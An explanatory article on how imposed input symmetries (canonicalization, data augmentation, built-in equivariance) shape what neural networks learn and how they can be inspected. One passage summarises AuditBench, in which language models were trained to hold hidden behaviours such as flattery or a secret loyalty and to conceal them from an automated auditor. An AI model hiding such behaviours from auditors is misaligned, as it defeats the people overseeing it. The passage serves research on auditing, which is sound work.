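# How Imposed Input Symmetries Shape What Neural Networks Learn and How Well They Can Be Audited

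## What does it mean to impose a symmetry on a network's inputs?

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples to change the weights little by little until the network's outputs are mostly right. A network that classifies photographs takes each one as a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "dog" or "cat".

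Flipping a photograph of a dog left to right moves nearly every number in its grid of pixel values, but the picture still shows a dog, and the classifier's designer wants both versions to get the same label. The arithmetic of an ordinary network doesn't guarantee this. *Reflection Invariance* (2015), a position paper, showed that the leading vision algorithms of its day gave inconsistent results for a photograph and its mirror image.

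A designer can impose the symmetry, rather than leave it to training, by arranging the input pipeline, the training data or the architecture so that the flip makes no difference. Designers do the same for rotated molecules, reordered lists and board games in which the two players swap sides. A symmetry counts as imposed whether or not the problem has it.

### Groups and orbits

A transformation is a rule that maps any input to another input. Designers usually work with a set of transformations and want it to be a symmetry group, meaning that each transformation can be undone by one in the set, and applying one after another is always equivalent to applying a single one in the set. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are a standard example. Rotating by 90 degrees and then by 180 is the same as rotating by 270, and rotating by 270 undoes a rotation by 90. The set must include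 the 0-degree rotation because that is the result of applying a rotation and then undoing it. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the formal conditions: closure, associativity, an identity and inverses.

The mirror flip and the transformation that changes nothing form a group of two. The reorderings of ten items form a group of 3,628,800, and rotations through any angle form an infinite group.

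If g is a member of the group, gx is the input x after g has acted on it. The orbit of x is the set of all gx that the group can produce. Under the mirror group, a photograph and its reflection make up one orbit. Under quarter-turns, most photographs have an orbit of four images, but a picture of a centred disc has an orbit of one because every turn leaves it unchanged.

### Invariance and equivariance

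A function f is invariant if it gives the same output for every member of an orbit:

f(gx) = f(x)

The dog classifier should be invariant to the flip: the pixels move and the label stays put.

A function is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input:

f(gx) = g f(x)

An object detector, which draws a box around the dog, should be equivariant. When the flip moves the dog from the left of the picture to the right, the box has to move with it.

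In the second equation, g acts on pictures on the left side and on boxes on the right. If g leaves the outputs unchanged, the second equation becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. Weiler's *Equivariant neural networks* illustrates both properties with a luggage scanner. If the scanner reports only whether a suitcase contains something dangerous, the order in which it receives the items should not affect the result. If it instead labels each item as safe or dangerous, reordering the items should reorder the labels in the same way.

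Ordinary networks rarely satisfy either equation by accident. Lippmann and Hamprecht give a counterexample using ReLU, a step in most of these networks that replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, so applying ReLU and then a half-turn gives (−1, −1). Applying the half-turn first and then ReLU gives (0, 0). Because the order changes the result, ReLU is not equivariant to rotation.

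Training can still bring a network close to satisfying the equations, so *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) treats invariance as a matter of degree. For an invariant task, its measure compares the network's output on each version of an input with the average output over the orbit, then averages the difference over a data set.

They also prove that a network can be invariant as a whole even if its parts are not, which matters to anyone inspecting those parts. Suppose an early stage of a network records the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, and a later stage adds the two values. Flipping the picture left to right swaps the values but doesn't change their sum. However, if an early stage is exactly invariant, everything after it is invariant too, because the later stages receive identical numbers for every member of the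 orbit.

### Symmetries of the world, the data, the task and the network

The word "symmetry" can refer to four different things here, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

- A symmetry of the world is a fact about objects or physical laws. Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy.
- A symmetry of the data set is a fact about frequencies: x and gx turn up equally often, or p(gx) = p(x), where p is the probability of meeting an input.
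- A symmetry of the task is a fact about correct answers: the right output for gx is the one that the right output for x implies.
- A symmetry of the network is a fact about the function that the trained network actually computes.

A task can be symmetric under a mirror flip even when the data set is not, as photographs containing text show. Signs are almost never printed backwards, so a large collection of photographs contains plenty of normal text and hardly any mirrored text. An animal classifier can safely ignore this difference, because a dog in front of a shop sign is still a dog after the flip. But for a network that reads the sign, the flip turns a "b" into a "d" and changes the right answer. Training both networks on flipped copies pushes them towards the same symmetry, which suits only the animal classifier. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual Chirality* that using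 flipped copies to enlarge a sample of images amounts to assuming that the images are symmetric to begin with.

Hands show the reverse mismatch. A hand is asymmetric, since no rotation turns a right hand into a left one. But right and left hands appear in pictures about equally often, as Lin and colleagues note, so the data are nearly symmetric.

A molecule's physics doesn't depend on how the molecule is oriented, but molecular data sets often favor certain orientations because whoever prepared the files chose a convention. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, built a test for such preferences. They leave half of a data set as it is, rotate each item in the other half at random, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. If the original data had no preferred orientation, no network could beat 50% accuracy on new examples. They tested several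 widely used data sets, including QM9 (small molecules) and ModelNet40 (three-dimensional models of everyday objects), and found that the orientations in all of them were far from uniform.

It is not always clear whether an asymmetry belongs to the task or to the data set. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) consider a digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns. They call the invariance correct for a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because the data never contain an upside-down 4. Lawrence and colleagues instead attribute the asymmetry between 6 and 9 to the data. They regard the two as distinct shapes that look alike, and cite the high accuracy with which networks can separate them. The disagreement depends on whether a rotated 6 ever coincides with a 9 that somebody wrote. No invariant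 network can classify both correctly if that happens; otherwise, the task is harder but still possible.

### How designers impose a symmetry, and why

There are three main ways to impose a symmetry. Canonicalization converts each input to one chosen member of its orbit before the network receives it, for example by turning every scanned page upright. Data augmentation trains the network on transformed copies of the data so that it learns to treat them alike. Built-in equivariance ties weights so that the network is equivariant whatever values training gives them.

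Imposing a symmetry is attractive partly because it leaves less to learn from data. Weiler illustrates this with curve fitting. If a curve is known to be symmetric about the vertical axis, a polynomial fitted to it can contain only even powers of x, which removes about half of the coefficients to estimate. Data from the right-hand side alone then determine the left-hand side as well.

The reduction can be much larger in a network. A layer that turns a list of eight numbers into another list of eight normally has 64 weights. If reordering the inputs must reorder the outputs in the same way, only two free weights remain, one multiplying each number and the other multiplying the sum of the list. Tying weights causes this reduction, whereas augmentation leaves the architecture unchanged and lets the network learn more from each example.

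Designers also want consistent answers. A molecule has no natural "up", so its predicted energy should not depend on how it happens to be oriented in the input file. Lippmann and Hamprecht stress that an exact, built-in symmetry also holds on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a learned symmetry may not.

Some designers have given up exact equivariance because of its drawbacks. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that equivariant architectures are complicated to implement, harder to scale, and too rigid when the real symmetry is only approximate. The designers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2 and relied on augmentation instead.

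### Features, circuits, probes and audits

Two networks with the same symmetry at the output may work quite differently inside. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out how a network arrives at its answers, starting from its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found families of neurons that respond to the same curve at different angles. As the researchers rotated a picture, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the next began. Each family is an example of learned equivariance, because it emerged from training and was not built into the architecture. The notion of a feature is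 useful, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

Single neurons often don't correspond to single features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is that the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. To separate these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network, on the activations of the network they are studying. The autoencoder's first layer has a very large number of units, but training allows only a few to be active at a time. The second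 layer rebuilds the original activations as a sum of directions, one for each active unit, and the researchers try to work out what each direction represents.

Rebuilding activations from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million directions into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. There is also no single correct dictionary, since different sparse autoencoders can split up the same activations in different ways.

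A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on a layer's activations for a thousand photographs and their mirror images to tell which are which. If the layer is exactly invariant to the flip, the probe can do no better than chance. Success shows only that the information has survived to that layer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its behaviour. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to remove or alter it and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

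An audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in a model by someone who does not know what the behaviour is. In an ordinary test, by contrast, the tester looks for a specific fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how difficult auditing is. The researchers gave each of 56 language models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the model not to disclose it. An automated investigator, run on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

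With ordinary chat alone, the investigator guessed right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little. For this investigator at least, choosing what to try on the model mattered more than seeing its internals.

An imposed symmetry affects which inputs an auditor chooses to test. No auditor can test every input, and if the network is designed to give the same answer for an input and its mirror image, testing only one of them seems enough. Whether it is safe to skip the other depends on what the symmetry does to the network. This raises three questions: what changes inside the network when a designer imposes a symmetry, whether the network becomes easier to interpret, and what an auditor may miss by taking the symmetry for granted.

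## How do canonicalization, augmentation and built-in equivariance work, and what does each guarantee?

The three methods are easiest to compare on a small network that takes two numbers, (a, b). The group has two members, one that leaves the pair unchanged and one that swaps it to give (b, a). The pairs (5, 2) and (2, 5) therefore form one orbit. An invariant network gives the same output for both. An equivariant network swaps its output when its input is swapped, so if it turns (5, 2) into (17, 11), it must turn (2, 5) into (11, 17).

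### Canonicalization

A canonicalizer c puts an input x into a standard form before an ordinary network f processes it, so the whole function is f(c(x)). For a pair of numbers whose order doesn't matter, c can put the larger number first. Both (5, 2) and (2, 5) then become (5, 2), so f returns the same answer for either. This is guaranteed for every f, even one with random weights, and it also holds for larger inputs, such as a chess board that a program flips to the perspective of the player to move.

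Equivariant outputs take one more step. The program records the transformation h(x) that leads from the canonical form back to x, and applies it to the output:

F(x) = h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x)

Suppose f marks the larger number with a 1, so it turns (5, 2) into (1, 0). For the input (2, 5), the canonicalizer swaps the numbers, f returns (1, 0), and the program swaps that back to (0, 1). Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* that this procedure makes any predictor equivariant if the canonicalizer is itself equivariant. In symbols, the canonicalizer h must satisfy h(gx) = g h(x) for every transformation g.

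Some canonicalizers are fixed rules, such as sorting, or sliding a cloud of points until its first point sits at the origin. A good rule is harder to write down for photographs or molecules, so Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, trained a small canonicalizing network alongside the main one. They found that this worked better than predefined heuristics. It was also competitive with other ways of learning equivariant functions, on tasks from image classification to predicting the motion of interacting bodies, and it ran faster.

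The small network, however, must itself be equivariant. A designer can build the symmetry into it, which is less demanding than building it into a large network. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) instead uses an ordinary network to score every transformed copy of the input. Both orders of a pair produce the same two copies, so the method selects the same one. This is practical only for small symmetry groups.

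A learned canonicalizer may also turn pictures to an unusual pose, which is a problem if the main network was trained on upright ones. *CP²* (2025) addresses this with an extra term in the training loss that penalizes the canonicalizer for turning pictures already in the usual pose.

### Ties and jumps

The rule "larger number first" does not determine whether to swap the numbers in (3, 3). This is harmless if the output is a single number, because both orders are the same input. If the output is a pair, an equivariant function must return two equal numbers, because swapping the input changes nothing. But f is an ordinary network and may return (1, 0). The rule does not determine which position should get the 1, and either choice violates f(gx) = g f(x).

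Inputs close to a tie cause a different problem. The pair (3.01, 3) gives an output near (1, 0) and the pair (3, 3.01) gives one near (0, 1), so a tiny change in the input reverses the output. The function is still equivariant, but it is discontinuous.

For a single-number output, sorting causes no such jump, because the sorted list changes continuously as the numbers change. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) shows that this is unusual by proving that no continuous canonicalizer exists for reordering two or more points in a space of two or more dimensions.

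Two points in a plane show why. Suppose a continuous canonicalizer lists the points in some order as they rotate half a turn around their midpoint. The points never meet, so their order in the list cannot change without a jump, and whichever point came first stays first. After the half turn, each point sits where the other started. The input is the same set as before, but the canonicalizer now lists the two positions in the opposite order, which contradicts the requirement that a set have only one canonical form. Numbers on a line avoid this contradiction because they cannot trade places without being equal at some moment.

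Dym and colleagues prove that any rule for canonicalizing rotations must also be discontinuous when a point cloud has at least as many points as dimensions. For example, a natural rule is to rotate a two-dimensional cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. As that point moves through the centre, the required rotation jumps by half a turn.

How much these jumps matter in practice depends on how often inputs fall near them. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) argues that jumps make training less stable and harm generalization, because very similar inputs can produce very different outputs.

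### Averaging instead of choosing

A designer can avoid the choice by running f on every member of the orbit and averaging the results. For the pair and a single-number output, that gives

f̄(a, b) = ½ [f(a, b) + f(b, a)]

The average is exactly invariant, and it is continuous whenever f is. But computing it for a set of ten points takes 3,628,800 runs of the network, one for each ordering.

Frame averaging, which Puny and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages over only a few transformations for each input, called a frame. Canonicalization is the special case in which every frame has one member. Frame averaging can still make a continuous network discontinuous. For reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, Dym and colleagues prove that the only frame that keeps every continuous network continuous is the whole group.

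A weighted frame solves this by giving each transformation a weight. Near a tie, each order gets a weight of about half, and as the inputs move apart, the weight of one order falls to zero. For ten distinct points in three dimensions, a weighted frame needs at most 27 orders at a time.

Lin and Levie also use a single transformation, but let the choice depend on the network. For each class, their method searches for the transformation that gives the highest score. For the pair, this gives max[f(a, b), f(b, a)]. The winning order may switch suddenly, but both orders have the same score at that point, so the output doesn't jump. In their tests on molecules, proteins and point clouds, the method classified better than ordinary canonicalization, augmentation and equivariant architectures, but it requires a search for every input.

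Kim and colleagues randomly sample transformations that are likely to bring an unusual input back to the kind of data the network was trained on. This guarantees a weaker form of equivariance, in which transforming the input transforms the probabilities of the possible outputs, but any two runs may disagree.

### The orbit average and the asymmetric part

Averaging is also a useful way to take a function apart. Subtracting the orbit average from a function leaves its asymmetric part, which for the pair is

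½ [f(a, b) − f(b, a)]

The function f(a, b) = 3a + b gives 17 for (5, 2) and 11 for (2, 5). The average over the two orders is 14, and the asymmetric part is +3 for (5, 2) and −3 for (2, 5). In general, 3a + b is the sum of a symmetric function, 2a + 2b, and an asymmetric one, a − b. An invariant function has no asymmetric part, so averaging doesn't change it.

Now suppose the task is to compute a − b. The right answers are 3 for (5, 2) and −3 for (2, 5), but an invariant network must return one number k for both. If the two orders are equally common, its average squared error is

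½ [(k − 3)² + (k + 3)²] = k² + 9

The best choice is k = 0, which leaves an error of 9. The same calculation gives zero for every other pair, so the best invariant network outputs 0 for every input. More data or more layers cannot help, because the target has no symmetric part.

The outcome is different if the training data contain only pairs with the larger number first. An invariant network can fit those pairs perfectly by learning |a − b|. It will then answer 3 for (2, 5) instead of −3, and this mistake won't show up in the training error.

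The designer could instead have declared that swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the output, so that f(b, a) = −f(a, b). This is also an equivariance, and the function a − b satisfies it. So how the designer thinks the output should transform matters, as well as which transformations are in the group.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation changes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Instead of the loss on each example, training uses the average loss over the example's orbit:

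L = average over examples (x, y) and transformations g of ℓ(f(gx), gy)

Here ℓ is the loss on one input. For an invariant task, the transformation doesn't change the correct answer, so gy = y. Few training programs compute the whole average. Most draw a random transformation each time they use an example, or make a fixed number of transformed copies in advance.

For squared error, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* that the orbit-averaged loss equals the squared error of the orbit average plus the average square of the asymmetric part. For example, if the right answer is 15 for both (5, 2) and (2, 5), the network f(a, b) = 3a + b answers 17 and 11, with squared errors of 4 and 16 and a mean of 10. The orbit average of 14 has a squared error of 1, and the asymmetric part contributes the other 3² = 9. Training on both orders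 therefore directly penalizes the asymmetric part.

That pressure applies only to inputs that come up in training. Suppose the training pairs contain numbers from 0 to 10, in both orders, and the right answer is a + b. A network could learn

f(a, b) = a + b + max(0, a − 10)

The last term is zero on every training pair, so the loss is zero and the network looks invariant. But the network outputs 17 for (12, 3) and 15 for (3, 12). No amount of augmentation with numbers up to 10 would remove the difference. Whether real training produces such a function is an empirical question, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

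Measurements on vision networks suggest that learned equivariance gradually weakens away from the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) evaluated 410 image classifiers and found that such models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, with a larger gap for images unlike the training data. Larger models, more data and modern training methods reduced equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it.

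A more technical question is how many transformations augmentation needs. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, answer it for a classical family of estimators that fit a weighted sum of fixed functions. Let r be the number of adjustable weights and r_inv the number that would remain if the function had to be invariant. With n examples and |S| random transformations, the expected error is, up to constants,

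r_inv / n + r / (n|S|)

The first term is what full augmentation would achieve. The second becomes negligible once |S| is somewhat larger than r / r_inv, however large the group is. For a weighted sum of ten numbers that should not depend on their order, r is 10 and r_inv is 1, so augmentation needs on the order of ten random permutations, not millions.

A small set of transformations can keep the average error low, but exact invariance on every input is much more demanding. Tahmasebi and colleagues also prove that, for a finite group and a sufficiently rich family of functions, no smaller set of equally weighted transformations can replace the whole group. Their theorems do not cover deep networks, where even using the full group does not guarantee invariance away from the training data.

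Augmentation can also make the training data less like the data the network will run on. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) account for this shift in a bound on the difference between training error and true error. Stronger transformations make the network depend less on individual examples, but they increase the shift and make the result more sensitive to which transformations happened to be drawn. Their analysis therefore supports moderate augmentation.

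### Built-in equivariance

For the two-number example, a short calculation gives the pattern that weight tying has to impose. A layer that turns the pair (a, b) into another pair normally has four weights:

first output = pa + qb

second output = ra + sb

For the swapped input (b, a), the first output becomes pb + qa. Equivariance requires this to equal the second output for the original input, so

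qa + pb = ra + sb

for all values of a and b. That is possible only if r = q and s = p. The weight matrix must have the rows (p, q) and (q, p), and if the layer also adds a constant to each output, the two constants must be equal.

With p = 3 and q = 1, the layer turns (5, 2) into (17, 11) and (2, 5) into (11, 17), as required. Training can change p and q but not the pattern, so the layer stays equivariant on every input.

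A stack of tied layers with ReLU between them is still equivariant, because ReLU applies the same function to each number separately and so commutes with the swap, though not with rotation. If the designer wants an invariant answer, a last step can add the two outputs or take the larger one.

The tied layer also keeps track of order in a very regular way. It multiplies the sum of the two numbers by p + q and their difference by p − q. In the example, the sum goes from 7 to 28 and the difference from 3 to 6. The difference, which carries all the information about which number came first, passes through the layer without mixing with the sum. It disappears only if p equals q or a later step, such as adding the outputs, removes it. (ReLU can mix the two, but the swap still acts on the result in a known way.)

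Convolution is the best-known case of weight tying. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in a picture, so shifting the picture shifts the output. In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended this to other groups. For quarter-turns, a group convolution applies each filter in four orientations and produces a stack of four maps. Giving the picture a quarter-turn turns each map and moves it to the next place in the stack. The two-number layer is the smallest example. It applies the "filter" (p, q) once to the pair as it stands and once to the swapped pair.

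The extra maps take memory and computing time. Bouyahia and colleagues point out that such networks need an extra dimension for each type of transformation. To handle any 3D rotation, designers often use features that rotate like arrows or more complicated geometric objects, and the special multiplications that combine these features are slow on ordinary hardware.

### The guarantees side by side

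| Method | Exact or approximate? | Where does pose information go? | What can still break the symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization | Exact if every member of an orbit gets the same canonical form | The canonicalizer removes it before the network; equivariant outputs need it again at the end | Ties, and a canonicalizer that treats members of an orbit differently |
| Averaging over the whole group | Exact | The network processes every pose, and the average cancels the differences | Averaging over only a random sample of the group |
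| Augmentation | Approximate | It can remain in the activations even when the output hardly changes | Inputs unlike the training data, a small network, too little training |
| Built-in equivariance | Exact for all weights and inputs | The layers carry it in a known form until some step discards it | An untied layer, or a detail such as the padding at the edge of an image |

The last column leaves out jumps because a function can have jumps and still be perfectly symmetric. But jumps are a reason to distrust a canonicalized network near a tie.

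### Two comparisons on molecules

An exact guarantee does not necessarily make a network more accurate. Comparisons are difficult because equivariant networks usually differ from the alternatives in many ways besides symmetry. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) holds nearly everything else constant.

Their network gives each atom in a molecule its own set of coordinate axes, which turn with the molecule. It describes the atom's surroundings in those axes and converts information from one set to another when atoms exchange messages. This makes the network exactly equivariant without tied weights. The augmented version uses the same architecture and training settings but gives all atoms the same randomly rotated axes.

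They trained both versions on varying fractions of QM9, a data set of small molecules, to predict two properties. The error of the exactly equivariant version fell faster as the data increased, but with little data the augmented version sometimes had the lower error. This reverses the usual expectation that a network with built-in symmetry has its greatest advantage when examples are scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues mention a similar result for a different architecture and data set, so the effect is probably not specific to QM9, but they don't explain it.

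The tested versions of local canonicalization also trained faster, completing 3.3 to 4.5 steps per second, against 0.8 for Equiformer, a widely used network with built-in equivariance. Equiformer was still more accurate on all four properties in the comparison. For one energy level, its average error was 14 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), against 19.1 meV for the best of the faster networks.

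Nowara and colleagues studied a harder task, generating new molecules from a given starting molecule. They compared VoxMol, a convolutional network with 111 million weights trained on randomly rotated molecules, with a version that had rotational equivariance built in. The equivariant version trained so slowly that they had to limit it to half a million weights, and one pass through the training data still took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for VoxMol.

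| Network | Stable molecules, original start | Stable molecules, rotated start |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance, 0.5 million weights | 41% | 41% |
| VoxMol, 111 million weights, augmented | 72% | 71% |
| VoxMol, 28 million weights, augmented | 67% | 64% |
| VoxMol, 111 million weights, half the data, augmented | 75% | 70% |
| VoxMol, 111 million weights, not augmented | 66% | 61% |

The full VoxMol produced far more stable molecules and was nearly unaffected by rotation, but only 57% of its molecules were unique, against 95% for the equivariant network. Because the networks differ in size, the comparison can't isolate the effect of equivariance. It does show how large a network each approach allowed for a similar training time.

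The smaller and less trained versions dropped by 3 to 5 percentage points. These drops are small compared with the variation between runs, but the chemical properties of the generated molecules also suggest that rotation affected these versions more than the full network. For one measure of polarity, the gap between results from original and rotated starts was more than ten times as large for the 28-million-weight network as for the full one. Yet all these networks handled rotation well when they only had to remove noise from a molecule, and even 1% of the training data was enough for that task. A network trained with augmentation can therefore pass a symmetry test on its training task but fail one when the same weights are used for something else.

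The full VoxMol's internal representations of the same molecule in two orientations differed considerably, although its outputs almost matched. The equivariant network's representations were identical. Nowara and colleagues suspect that VoxMol learns partly redundant representations for different orientations, which would help explain why it needs so many weights.

### Does built-in equivariance pay at scale?

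If a large enough network can learn a symmetry from augmented data, the extra computation needed to build it in may be wasted. AlphaFold 3, which moved from built-in equivariance to augmentation, is a prominent example of augmentation being good enough. But its success doesn't show how well an equivariant network would have done with the same amount of computation.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated collisions between solid objects. One was ordinary, and the other had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. The equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, even when fresh training data were effectively unlimited.

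When data were scarce and the networks went through them thousands of times, augmentation let the ordinary transformer do as well as the equivariant one. When every step used fresh data, augmentation did not help, which makes sense because the simulated scenes already came in many orientations.

Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and two types of network, and that their largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. They also counted theoretical operations rather than training time. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently, so a twofold advantage in loss could shrink or vanish on a real computer.

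The advantage was roughly constant in that study, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with computation. Their networks learned from up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on each atom. For each architecture, the loss fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and γ is a constant. A larger γ means that the loss falls faster as computation increases.

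| Network | How it treats rotation | γ | Loss remaining after a tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Features that rotate like arrows | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Features with finer directional detail | 0.403 | 40% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware and found the same ranking, which answers one of the main doubts about the earlier study. Training the unconstrained network on rotated copies did not improve its γ. In a separate test with only 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting but brought γ back only to about 0.14, and the gap to eSEN kept growing.

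Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the network to discover. The table supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, that much of the benefit seems to come from the geometric features that equivariant designs make available, and less from equivariance itself. EGNN and eSEN are both equivariant to rotation, yet γ differs much more between them than between EGNN and the unconstrained network. Allowing finer directional detail within eSEN raised γ again, although the symmetry stayed the same. Canonicalization could help separate the two effects, since it can make an otherwise unconstrained network equivariant, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left it for future work.

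## How do these choices change the features that vision networks learn?

VoxMol, the molecule generator trained with data augmentation, still had activations that depended on a molecule's orientation. This differs from how researchers often describe augmentation, as teaching a network to map all transformed copies of an input to one point. By that description, a network trained on rotated photographs should produce nearly the same activations for a photograph and all its rotated versions.

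He, Williams and Harvey (2026) raise a different objection in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*. Even where the collapse happens, it involves only the altered images, so it doesn't show how the network arranges unaltered images relative to one another, such as whether the cats have moved closer to the dogs. This matters most for augmentations like heavy noise, which produce training images unlike any the network will process in use.

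### Comparing how two networks arrange clean images

He and colleagues use a measure called the Riemannian shape distance. It compares one layer of two networks in four steps:

1. Run the same clean images through both networks and record the layer's activations. If the layer has N neurons, each image becomes a point in N-dimensional space, and each network produces a cloud of points.
2. Move each cloud so that its centre is at the origin, and rescale it so that the squares of all its coordinates add up to 1.
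3. Rotate or reflect one cloud until it matches the other as closely as possible, keeping track of which point belongs to which image.
4. Multiply the matching coordinates of the two clouds and add up the products. The distance is the angle whose cosine is this sum.

Suppose one network places four images at the corners of a square, and another places them at the corresponding corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. The sum is about 0.95, which gives a distance of 18 degrees. If the second network had produced a larger, tilted square, the distance would be zero. The third step is necessary because neurons aren't numbered consistently across networks, so neuron 5 in one may play the same role as neuron 12 in the other.

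Most of the networks were copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Some were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. He and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying the type and strength of augmentation. They then compared the networks' activations for 10,000 clean test images.

As the noise added to the training images increased, the arrangement of the clean images changed smoothly, and so regularly that a linear formula could estimate the strength of the noise from the arrangement alone. Without the rotation step, this regularity disappeared, even among networks that started from identical weights.

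Training also involves chance, so He and colleagues compared the effect of augmentation with the effect of changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When they added noise to a square patch of each image, the two effects were about the same size up to a noise standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Stronger noise changed the arrangement more than a new seed did. A researcher who compares a single augmented network with a single ordinary one could therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of the augmentation.

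Different augmentations moved the arrangement in different directions. He and colleagues tested eight: rotation, shear, cropping, blanking out a square, color changes, conversion to gray and two kinds of noise. The directions, measured from the network without augmentation, were about 60 to 81 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with about a million dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so He and colleagues suggest that the smaller angles may reflect a real similarity between augmentations.

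Chance variation could also produce such angles. If it leaves three training runs about equally far from one another, they form a triangle with angles of about 60 degrees. The angles are therefore weak evidence that the augmentations have something in common. There is better evidence that their differences matter. When He and colleagues averaged the predictions of networks trained with two augmentations, accuracy tended to improve more if the directions were further apart.

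Most of these augmentations are not strict symmetries. A crop, for example, can't be undone because it discards part of the picture. The eight augmentations did not include the mirror flip, which is a symmetry.

### Which layers keep track of pose?

To see how a layer responds to a rotation or shift, researchers have to compare its activations for an image and a transformed copy. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) does this with two scores, one for equivariance and one for invariance.

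A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, each recording where one pattern appears in the image. The method pairs weighted combinations of positions in the original image's maps with combinations in the transformed image's maps, choosing pairs whose values rise and fall together across many images and maps. The equivariance score is the average correlation between the paired combinations. The invariance score is high only if the paired combinations also put their weight on the same positions. If a shift moves a response from the left of a map to the right, the left position in the original image's map will correlate with the right position in the transformed image's map, giving high equivariance and low invariance.

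A perfectly invariant layer gets 1 on both scores, because its maps don't change. A high equivariance score is therefore a sign of retained pose information only when the invariance score is low.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai applied small random rotations, shifts and changes of size to images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. In the early layers of ResNet-18, equivariance was about 0.95 and invariance about 0.11, so these layers kept nearly all the information about pose. In deeper layers, equivariance fell and invariance rose. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

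Augmenting the training data with the same transformations raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. Both scores were still far below 1, which they would have approached if augmentation had collapsed the transformed copies of each image onto one point.

The pattern depends on the task and the architecture. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so its later layers, called the decoder, must put the labels back in the right places. Augmentation raised equivariance in an early decoder layer from 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance stayed low. In U-Net, a segmentation network that passes activations from early layers directly to the decoder, equivariance fell and then recovered. A ViT trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, had almost no invariance at any depth (scores of 0.03 to 0.06). The scores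 measure only linear relationships, so a layer could still encode pose nonlinearly.

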